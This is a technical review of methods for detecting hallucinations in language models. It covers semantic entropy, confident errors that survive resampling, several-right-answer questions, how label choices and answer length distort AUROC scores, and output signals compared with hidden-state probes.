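Developers who can't retrain a model can try to get more varied answers by changing its prompts or sampling settings, but raising the temperature often isn't enough. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports gaps of more than 14 between a tuned model's two highest logits. With a gap of 14, the second option has about one chance in a million at temperature 1 and one in a thousand at temperature 2, the highest setting the interfaces allow. The temperature would have to be near 17 to make the second option a realistic choice.

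Paraphrasing the prompt worked better in the same study. Across five survey tasks and four tuned models, it raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, while superficial changes raised it by 0.01. But survey questions have no right answers, so these results don't show whether the added variety appears mainly where a model is wrong.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tested ordinary sampling, prompts that ask for several different answers at once, and a method in which the model brainstorms ideas before writing. On stories that begin "Once upon a time", the tuned models had much lower semantic entropy than their base versions under all three methods. Another prompting method, *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), did better on its own measure, recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity, according to Liu.

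These gains are in variety, which doesn't detect errors on its own. A model asked for five different capitals of Australia has to list four wrong ones, even if it would answer correctly when asked for just one. Counting the clusters in such lists would make every question look risky. Detecting errors would also require prompting the model to state how likely each answer is, and the result would then depend on whether those stated probabilities are accurate.

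The remaining option is to sample from the base model and compare its answers with the tuned model's. Base models are often well calibrated when they answer directly, so the share of base samples that agree with the tuned model's answer could be a good confidence score. None of these studies measures how much this would improve detection. The method would need short answers and a few solved examples in the prompt, because Liu's base models produced more than nine clusters in ten samples on open questions. It would also miss anything the model learned during post-training, and it requires access to the base weights.

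## Confident errors and correct answers that look uncertain

A detector misses an error when the model gives a false answer with high probability, and it raises a false alarm when the model has several good answers to choose from. More samples and better clustering can't fully solve either problem, because both would remain even if a developer knew the model's exact distribution over meanings.

### What the model's distribution can't show

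Suppose a model assigns the same probabilities to its answers to two questions: 0.97 to the top answer, 0.02 to the second and 0.01 to the third. The top answer is true for one question and false for the other. Any score that depends only on these probabilities, such as semantic entropy (0.15 here), is the same for both questions.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a general version of this. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, $p$, with the true distribution of answers, $p^*$, and measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

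$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k} p^*_k \ln \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

If a question has only one right answer, the error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. The proof compares two possible true distributions $p^*$ for any model distribution $p$ over $K$ answers. If $p^*$ equals $p$, the error is zero. If $p^*$ gives probability 1 to the model's least likely answer, to which the model gives a probability of at most $1/K$, the error is at least $\ln K$. Since $p$ is the same in both cases, no score computed from $p$ alone can distinguish them.

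Tomov and colleagues also explain why such scores still work on average when each question has one right answer. High entropy guarantees a sizeable error. With three possible answers and an entropy of 0.95 or more, no answer can have a probability above about 0.60, so the error is at least 0.51. Low entropy offers no such guarantee for a single answer, only a limit on how often confident answers are wrong. An entropy of 0.20 or less means that one answer has a probability of at least $\gamma = 0.95$. Among all questions like this, the share that the model gets right is at least

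$$1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(\text{low entropy})}$$

where $\bar L$ is the model's average loss over all questions. If the average loss is 0.3 and 60% of questions have low entropy, at least 83% of the confident answers are right. If the average loss is 1, the guarantee falls to 44%. Confidence is therefore least reassuring on subjects where the model does badly overall.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

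A model that learned a falsehood in training is likely to repeat it with confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model answers correctly in another context. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with more natural prompts.

To find out what a model knows, *HACK* asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The models rarely gave a mix of right and wrong answers to the same question. On TriviaQA, they got all six answers right for about 66% of questions and all six wrong for about 30%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, those figures were about 32% and 63%.

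The researchers then changed the text before the questions with six right answers. In one of the first paper's two prompts, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob only needs to pass a test and is less able than his friend Alice. A model might answer wrongly because it is imitating Bob, so *HACK* added instructions to be truthful and requests that resemble real users' messages, which annotators rated as neutral. The models still gave wrong answers to 4 to 5% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7 to 12% of the known Natural Questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

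To check the knowledge test, Simhi and colleagues added a vector that shifted the models' hidden states towards those seen with right answers. This corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7% of the errors on questions the models had always got wrong.

Finally, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. They counted errors on the confident side of the cut-off as highly certain. These made up between 10 and 40% of the errors in the first paper and between 9 and 43% in *HACK*. The table shows some of the *HACK* results as percentages of the errors on known questions.

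| Model | Token probability, TriviaQA | Token probability, Natural Questions | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 18 | 40 | 11 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 22 | 29 | 23 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 27 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 25 | 29 | 21 | 24 |

Answers described as "highly certain" can be less certain than the phrase suggests. In one test of the Mistral base model, the cut-off was a probability of 0.5. Some errors above it were to be expected, because any imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side of its best cut-off. The evidence is stronger for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where about 20% of the errors in the same test had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. Even then, the first token doesn't always determine the answer, since "New" could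 begin "New York" or "New Jersey". The semantic entropy results use the 2023 formula, which Farquhar and colleagues later replaced with a better one.

The confident errors, however, overlap across prompts more than chance would predict, which suggests they aren't random noise. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that the Llama base model made with high token probability on Natural Questions under different realistic prompts. The sets of errors from two prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.05 for randomly selected sets of the same size. Using a larger model didn't remove the problem either. Certainty on wrong answers was about the same or slightly higher for Gemma 2 27B than for the 9-billion-parameter version.

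The 9 to 43% range covers only errors on questions the model could answer. For Llama with realistic prompts, such errors make up roughly 10% of all its errors on TriviaQA and 5% on Natural Questions. Most of the rest are on questions it got wrong all six times, and the study doesn't measure how certain the model was about those. The range is therefore not an estimate of how many hallucinations a detector would miss.

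Confident errors on questions whose answers the model knows may also be easier to expose than learned falsehoods, because a different prompt can produce the right answer. Comparing models could also help, because two models made mostly different errors on questions they could both answer. The Jaccard similarity between their lists of errors was only 0.09 to 0.16.

### Errors that survive resampling

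*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one group of confident errors by instruction-tuned models persisted over ten new samples. When it tested detectors only on answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement among samples performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Selecting answers in this way makes errors very hard to detect by resampling. An answer with probability 0.95 appears in all ten samples 60% of the time, and one with probability 0.99 does so 90% of the time, so there is little disagreement to measure. Token entropy did better on the same answers, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. It also reflects how the model divides the last few per cent of probability, which ten samples would rarely reveal. Neither method can separate true and false answers that have exactly the same distribution,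 but many confident errors evidently have slightly different distributions from confident right answers.

*DECK* (2026) classifies errors by whether they recur across samples and whether their tokens have high probability. Comparing samples misses every recurring error, but token probabilities can flag the ones whose tokens have low probability. Both methods generally miss recurring errors whose tokens have high probability. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), recurring errors were harder to detect than varying ones across 12 settings, and whether a given prompt produced a recurring error depended on the model.

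In July 2026, Chakrabarti tested resampling on errors that follow from earlier ones in a long answer. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote answers on 401 topics, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti then computed semantic entropy from 25 resamples for the false claims, and compared the first claim in each run of false claims with those directly after it. Average entropy was lower for the later claims, at 0.26 compared with 0.37 in the smallest model and 0.17 compared with 0.26 in the largest. There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first claims.

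Token entropy showed a similar pattern. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.57 just before the first false claim in an answer, rose to 1.39 as the claim began, then settled at about 0.63. Once the model had written the doubtful token, the text that followed was easy to predict.

Chakrabarti concludes that detectors of this kind can't detect the later errors, but the test doesn't establish that because the averages include only false claims. If entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, a detector could rank the claims just as well as before. He doesn't claim to have compared detectors' performance, and he leaves a direct comparison to later work.

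His results also suggest a partial remedy, in which a detector that flags a claim also raises the risk scores of the claims that come next, even if their own entropy is low. In answers from the 8-billion-parameter model that contained both true and false claims, 50% of claims after a false one were false, compared with 29% after a true one.

For errors that come from false knowledge, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends checking the answer against external evidence. A second language model can supply some of this evidence, but *DECK* warns that models trained on the same data may share misconceptions.

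### Questions with several right answers

False alarms arise because answers can vary for reasons other than ignorance. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called *epistemic*, and better training data could in principle reduce it. Uncertainty that comes from the question, because several answers are valid, is called *aleatoric*. In the notation of Tomov and colleagues, the two add up to the model's average loss:

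$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p_k}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p^*_k}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

One test question asks for a component of the fire triangle. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, with true probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that gives them these exact probabilities has a semantic entropy of 1.1 and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that spreads the same probabilities over three possible birthplaces for one person also has an entropy of 1.1, but it is wrong at least 64% of the time. With ten samples, a detector based on semantic entropy would give both questions a high risk score.

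Correct code can also look uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and found that larger models wrote code that was varied but correct. One program might reverse a list with a loop and another with a built-in function, and both would pass the tests. High entropy over the programs' text would then reflect a choice of methods rather than a lack of skill. Comparing the programs' outputs on the same inputs would remove much of this variation.

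Tomov and colleagues built two datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, to test detectors on questions like the one about fire. They estimated each answer's true probability from how often it occurs in text together with the question's subject. The detectors they tested did little better than chance at estimating epistemic uncertainty.

This result is only indirectly about hallucination, because epistemic uncertainty by this definition can be high even when every answer is right. Suppose a model answers "heat" with probability 0.98 and gives 0.01 to each of the other two components. All its answers are right, but its epistemic uncertainty is 1.9 because its probabilities don't match the frequencies in the text. A detector that gives this model a low risk score misses the divergence, though the score is appropriate for a correct answer.

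Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, accepted any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what a user needs. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one asks for any of several right answers, and one leaves out information needed to answer it. An example of the second type is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that names each faction half the time is always right but has an entropy of 0.69.

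They tested 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows average prediction rejection ratios, where random refusals score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The last two columns mix ambiguous questions with the other kinds.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
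| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Number of clusters | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Every method performed worse on questions with several valid answers, but most still did much better than refusing questions at random. The problem affects token probabilities as well as sampling, because if $N$ valid answers are equally likely, each has a probability of only $1/N$. Accuracy was similar on questions with one valid answer and questions with several, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. Stated confidence had the largest average drop in performance, but its performance fell little for GPT-4.1 and sharply for Llama 3.3 70B.

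### Ambiguous questions

Goloburda and colleagues found that risk scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on ordinary wrong answers, although different readings of a question can lead to different answers and might be expected to cause false alarms. The scores were lower because the models almost never asked for clarification and usually picked one reading and answered as if it were the only one. When a model makes the same assumption each time, all ten samples can agree.

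*MAQA* (2024) is consistent with this. In its own dataset, AUROC fell much more from single-answer to multi-answer questions than it did in AmbigQA, an earlier set of ambiguous questions. The paper suggests that the drop is smaller in AmbigQA because most of its questions seem to call for a single answer.

For the ambiguous questions in the table, Goloburda and colleagues marked every answer as wrong unless the model asked for clarification. Such an answer can be true under one reading, so a low score on these questions partly reflects a failure to detect unclear questions rather than false answers.

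### Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

No function of a single output distribution can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so any method that separates them needs other information. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes one approach for medical questions, which is to generate several clarified versions of the question and compare the answers. Suppose someone asks whether a dose is safe without saying whether it is for an adult or a child. If the model always says "yes" for an adult and "no" for a child, and the two readings are equally likely, the overall entropy is 0.69. The entropy within each reading is zero, so all the uncertainty comes from the question. If the model instead says "yes" half the time for both readings, the overall entropy is still 0.69, but clarifying the question doesn't reduce it. The system should ask the user for clarification in the first case and give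 a warning in the second. Generating many clarifications takes time, which is a problem for medical systems that have to answer quickly.

*Iterative prompting* changes the prompt in a different way. As Chakrabarti notes, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) use it to separate the two kinds of uncertainty within one model. The method puts an earlier answer back into the prompt and checks whether it changes the next one. If the model knows several right answers, seeing one of them shouldn't make the others less plausible. If it is guessing, it may simply copy the answer it has seen. The *mutual information* between two successive answers $a$ and $b$ measures this dependence:

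$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

In a made-up example, a model asked to name a Civil War faction gives each of the two names half the time, even after seeing either one in the prompt, so the mutual information is zero. The same model gives 1912 and 1913 equally often as the year a bridge opened, but after seeing either year in the prompt it repeats that year 90% of the time, so the mutual information is 0.37. Both questions have an entropy of 0.69, but only the second gets a high risk score.

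This can go wrong if the model treats the earlier answer as a request for a different one. If it always named the other faction, the mutual information would be 0.69, the maximum for two answers, and the method would raise the false alarm again. The method also can't catch errors that entropy misses, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the answers. A falsehood that the model repeats every time still scores zero.

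Comparing several models doesn't reliably separate the two kinds either. Tomov and colleagues point out that disagreement is at its maximum when each model always gives a different answer, even if every answer is valid.

### How much error semantic entropy leaves

Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, so their method isn't meant to catch a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample. Flagging correct answers because they vary is still an error, since correct answers aren't confabulations.

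Their results put a limit on how many errors were completely repeatable. A wrong answer with a semantic entropy of zero can at best tie with a right one, so if a share $s$ of the wrong answers has zero entropy, then

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The average AUROC in the 2024 experiments was 0.79, so $s$ can't be more than 42% on average. The true share may be much lower, because imperfect ranking of the other answers also reduces the AUROC.

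More direct figures vary with the model and the questions. Li and colleagues found 12% for Llama 3 8B Instruct on SQuAD, but they counted only errors with ten identical outputs, so including errors that recur in different words would raise the figure. Liu's results for Qwen3-14B imply about 38%, but on questions chosen because they invite misconceptions.

The errors that remain after filtering matter most to a user. The strictest filter that semantic entropy allows refuses every question on which the samples disagree in meaning. In Ma and colleagues' tests, 14 to 44% of the answers that passed this filter would still have been wrong. By Liu's figures, it would refuse about 60% of the questions and raise accuracy only from about 55% to 57%.

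## How labels, answer length and metrics distort detection scores

Published AUROCs for the same method can differ by about 0.1 even on the same questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the 2024 experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, but 0.70 when Nikitin and colleagues tested it on the same five datasets with Llama 2 70B Chat. Some of these gaps come from how researchers decide which answers are wrong, and would appear even if the detector and the answers stayed the same.

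### From a question to a label

Researchers usually take a question and a reference answer from a dataset, let the model answer, and have a program compare its answer with the reference. The program labels the model's answer right or wrong, and the AUROC measures how well the detector's scores separate answers labeled right from those labeled wrong.

The reference answer is the first source of error. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that asks for one element shown on a topographic map. The reference answer is "Relief", so a program that compares words rejects the equally good answer "Elevation".

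The comparison itself causes more errors. Many studies use ROUGE-L. If the longest word sequence that the two texts share has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the usual version of the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

Janiak and colleagues count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3. One of their questions asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A correct twelve-word answer that ends in "1813" scores 2/13, or about 0.15, so it counts as wrong. Another question asks how many episodes are in a season of *Grey's Anatomy*. The false answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it counts as right.

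Researchers also have to choose the cut-off score at which an answer counts as correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 in earlier studies. If the reference is a single word, a cut-off of 0.1 accepts correct answers of up to 19 words, 0.3 accepts up to 5, and 0.5 up to 3.

A more lenient rule accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. This removes the penalty for long answers but also accepts some wrong ones. Datta and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Houghton County, which is Houghton. The model answered that Houghton County is in Michigan and that its county seat is Hancock. The rule accepted this answer because it contains "Houghton".

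### Replacing word overlap with a judge

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the labels affect detection scores by scoring the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They tested Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table shows average AUROCs over the three datasets for prompts without solved examples.

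| Detector | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Length of the answer | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.780 | 0.680 |

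Answer length was the best of nine detectors for both models with overlap labels, but semantic entropy was the best for both with the judge's labels. Three of the Llama scores in the table rose with the judge's labels, so better labels don't always lower the scores. The distortion was worst for Mistral, which often didn't follow the instruction to answer as briefly as possible. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% when scored by ROUGE-L and 39.0% when scored by the judge.

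Among detectors not based on answer length, perplexity has the largest drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% fall because they divide the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%, and it removes about three-quarters of perplexity's advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

The original 0.852 may also be misleading because the researchers seem to have chosen the direction of each score after seeing the labels. None of the 216 AUROCs in the study's full results is below 0.5, although several are within 0.02 of it. Longer answers from Mistral tended to have lower perplexity, so if overlap labels mark long answers wrong, *low* perplexity would appear to predict errors.

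Adding five solved examples to the prompt made the answers more like the references and narrowed the gap between the two kinds of label. For semantic entropy on Mistral, the gap shrank from 0.070 to 0.018. Differences in prompts may therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies.

To check the judge, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L classified as wrong were wrong according to the annotators, compared with 74% of those the judge classified as wrong. The researchers picked the sample to study conflicts between the two methods, so these percentages are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary answers.

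### Random errors and shared bias

Label errors do different kinds of damage depending on whether they are related to the detector's scores. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that are really right. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores, a formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(1 - a - b)$$

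With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and a perfect detector appears to have 0.90. Random label errors move every method's score closer to 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough data the ranking of methods stays the same. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which studies answers based on retrieved documents, also found that noisy labels made detectors perform worse.

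Some of the errors in Janiak and colleagues' overlap labels must depend on answer length. ROUGE-L marked 92.2% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as wrong, while the judge marked 61.0%. If the judge is correct, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were right. If those errors were random, no detector could score above 0.83 against the ROUGE-L labels, but answer length scored 0.934.

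A made-up example shows how this happens. It has eight answers to questions with one-word reference answers. The right answers contain the reference word and the wrong ones don't. The last row gives risk scores from a detector that compares samples.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
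| Words | 1 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label at 0.3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Sampling risk | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Measured against the truth, the number of words has an AUROC of 0.5 and the sampling detector has a perfect 1. Measured against the labels, the number of words scores 11/12, or 0.92, because C and D are long and labelled as errors. The sampling detector drops to 8/12, or 0.67, because it correctly gives C and D low risk, so it now ranks below the number of words.

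Santilli and colleagues call this *mutual bias*. It affects any detector whose score depends on length, including sequence probability. They compared eight uncertainty scores under seven ways of labelling answers, using four datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. Counts of tokens or characters were competitive under labels based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. Four annotators labelled each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most.

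Factors other than length may also affect both the detector's score and the correctness label. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce overlap with the reference answer. An answer's style may affect both a judge's assessment and the confidence that a model states. If the same language model judges the answers and forms part of the detector, the judge and the detector may make the same mistakes.

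### When length is a real signal

Answer length still detected some errors under Janiak and colleagues' judge labels. With solved examples in the prompt, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, length did better than perplexity, which had an AUROC of 0.635.

Refusals explain part of this. The researchers counted them as hallucinations, so a detector is scored as correct when it flags one. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is also much longer than a short answer such as "Paris". On NQ-Open, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as wrong.

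Refusals can't fully explain why answer length helps detect hallucinations. Mistral refused only 11 TriviaQA questions, and the length of a single answer still scored 0.729. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Santilli and colleagues may have found length less useful because they asked for a single brief but complete sentence, so length probably varied less. Any new detector should therefore beat the length baseline under reliable labels, but a length cut-off is unlikely to transfer to a different prompt.

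### What one AUROC leaves out

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different shares of errors at the same false alarm rate. Suppose the first scores half of the wrong answers above every right answer and ranks the other half randomly among the right ones. The second scores half of the right answers below every wrong answer and ranks the other half randomly among the wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If users tolerate false alarms on 5% of right answers, the first detector catches about 53% of errors and the second catches 10%.

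A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss most errors at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to catching about 31% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Real scores may have other distributions, so a study needs to report the share of errors caught at a given false-alarm rate directly.

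How useful a detector's alarms are depends on the model's accuracy. If the model errs on 40% of questions, about 80% of the answers the detector flags are wrong. If the model errs on only 2%, the same detector still has an AUROC of 0.79, but only about 11% of the answers it flags are wrong.

Label errors also distort AUROC more when the model is more accurate. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, at random, and the detector's true AUROC is 0.80. If the model is right half the time, the measured AUROC is 0.77. If it is right 95% of the time, half of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.65. A detector can therefore seem to get worse on a better model because more of the answers labelled wrong are the judge's mistakes.

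Combining different kinds of questions can have the opposite effect. If two datasets of equal size have 10% and 70% wrong answers, a detector that only identifies which dataset a question comes from has an AUROC of 0.5 on each, but 0.81 on the two together. In *HalluScan*, the highest hallucination rate among three subject areas was 37 times the lowest. Its best AUROC on the combined answers, 0.688, may therefore partly reflect differences between subjects. Patterns within a single dataset can also inflate scores. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that a spurious correlation in the RAGTruth dataset accounted for much of the leading detectors' performance.

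AUROC also ignores calibration, which needs a separate test.

### What a sound test needs

To test a detector, researchers need labels from a judge whose accuracy people have checked on a random sample of the same answers. Reporting the judge's error rates separately for right and wrong answers lets readers estimate how much labeling errors lower the measured AUROC. The judge should not be the same model that the detector uses, and refusals should have their own category.

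Every comparison should include answer length and sequence probability because they need no extra samples. Researchers also need to choose each detector's direction and settings on questions not used in the test. They should report the AUROC for each dataset, the share of errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, and the model's accuracy.

The answers have to come from the model under test. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, object to scoring one model's text with another model's token probabilities, because the second model might have written something else. When each model writes freely, its new answers have to be labelled every time, which is a practical reason to use automatic judges.

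### Many scores under one protocol

Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, LM-Polygraph, compares 29 methods with the same code and data. For questions, translations and summaries, they avoid a cut-off between right and wrong by measuring the quality of each output on a continuous scale. They then calculate the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) from the average quality of the outputs that remain as a system refuses more and more of the riskiest ones:

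$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{detector}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under the curve of average quality for one way of choosing what to refuse. If the areas are 0.60 for random refusals, 0.90 for perfect ones and 0.75 for the detector, the PRR is 0.5.

The table gives PRRs for two base models, Mistral 7B and StableLM 2 12B, grouped by the number of characters in the output. The quality measure is AlignScore, a model trained to predict whether one text supports another. The "degree" method uses an entailment model to measure how similar each sample is to the others.

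| Method | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Degree, with entailment | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

For the shortest outputs, sequence probability did as well as any method that needed extra samples. It was among the five best methods overall on questions, although many earlier studies had left it out. Its performance fell steadily as outputs got longer, while the performance of methods that compare samples declined much less. However, the length groups mix different tasks. The shortest outputs are probably mostly letters from multiple-choice questions, and the longer ones include translations, summaries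 and mathematical solutions, so length alone may not cause the pattern.

Vashurin and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models using only the models' text and found that the best method also depended on the task. Comparing samples worked better than stated confidence on TriviaQA and CoQA's conversational questions, but worse on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that when the answer is one of a few letters, samples have little room to differ in informative ways.

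Even under this common protocol, a detection method and the quality measure used to score it can share biases. On translations, methods that use an entailment model to compare samples clearly did best when AlignScore measured quality. When COMET, a measure designed for translation, replaced AlignScore, no method clearly won. AlignScore's training data include entailment examples, so it may share errors with those methods. On summaries, one method based on token probabilities beat the others by a wide margin under ROUGE-L, but not under AlignScore. A method's lead is more convincing when it holds under two quality measures that work differently.

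Vashurin and colleagues also use the benchmark to test ways of turning raw scores into calibrated confidence. They prefer a method that uses separate answers of known quality to fit a curve from uncertainty to expected quality. This makes the scores easier to interpret and never reverses the order in which the detector ranked two answers.

### Languages with little training data

Datta and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on translated questions. On questions about capitals, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali. Accuracy changed several times as much as the detectors' AUROC, so they conclude that the detectors are relatively robust.

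This comparison makes the detectors look more stable than they are. The published ratios imply that semantic entropy's average AUROC on questions about capitals differed from its English value by about 0.10 in Bengali and 0.12 in Hindi and Urdu. The ratios don't show whether the AUROC rose or fell, but a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would mean the detector lost a third of its advantage over chance. A difference of 0.10 is also as large as the whole benefit of clustering in the 2024 semantic entropy experiments. On questions about which country a place is in, the difference was smaller, about 0.07 in both Bengali and Urdu.

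Labels were also less reliable outside English. Datta and colleagues checked their substring rule against human labels on 50 of the largest model's answers for each question type in each language. For questions about capitals, the two agreed 90% of the time in English and 80 to 82% in the other four languages. Most of the rule's errors outside English came from marking correct answers wrong because their spelling differed from the reference. These errors make the models look less accurate than they are and may account for some of the change in AUROC.

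A language-model judge doesn't fully solve this. Vashurin and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels for claims in biographies matched human labels for 98% of claims in English but 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The text in each language came from different models, so the gap may not be due to language alone. But a judge checked only in English may make more mistakes in Bengali, so a developer who wants to use a detector in Bengali needs people who read the language to label some answers.

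## Output signals compared with probes on hidden states

A probe on hidden states can draw on more information than an output-level score, such as the average entropy of an answer's tokens or the agreement among ten samples. But it requires training data and access to the model's weights, and the pattern it learns may not be a sign of error.

### What each method can see

The final layer's hidden state contains all the information in the next-token probabilities, but it may not hold much more. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,000 numbers. Each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers after a rescaling step. A complete list of logprobs therefore gives 100,000 equations for about 4,000 unknowns, which is normally enough to work out the rescaled state. Most of the information is lost later, when a provider returns only 20 logprobs per token or a detector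 averages them. Probes can also read the middle layers, which may hold information that the final layer no longer needs for choosing the next token.

A linear probe can still miss information that the hidden state contains. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, and the difference between the two logits is −3, 0 or 3 on equally many questions. A linear probe can read this difference, but the model is uncertain only when the difference is 0. A score that rises with the difference therefore ranks the uncertain questions between those with a confident "no" and those with a confident "yes". Its AUROC for detecting the uncertain questions is 0.5, while entropy identifies them perfectly. A linear probe can detect them only if the state also represents confidence along some other direction.

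Resampling shows the distribution over finished answers, which a single hidden state may not contain. Each new token depends on the hidden states at every earlier position, and the model keeps computing new ones as it writes. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, a small adapter could predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question when the model answered directly, but not when it reasoned first. A linear probe can compute much less than such an adapter, so running the model several times may be the only way to estimate the distribution of its answers to a long calculation.

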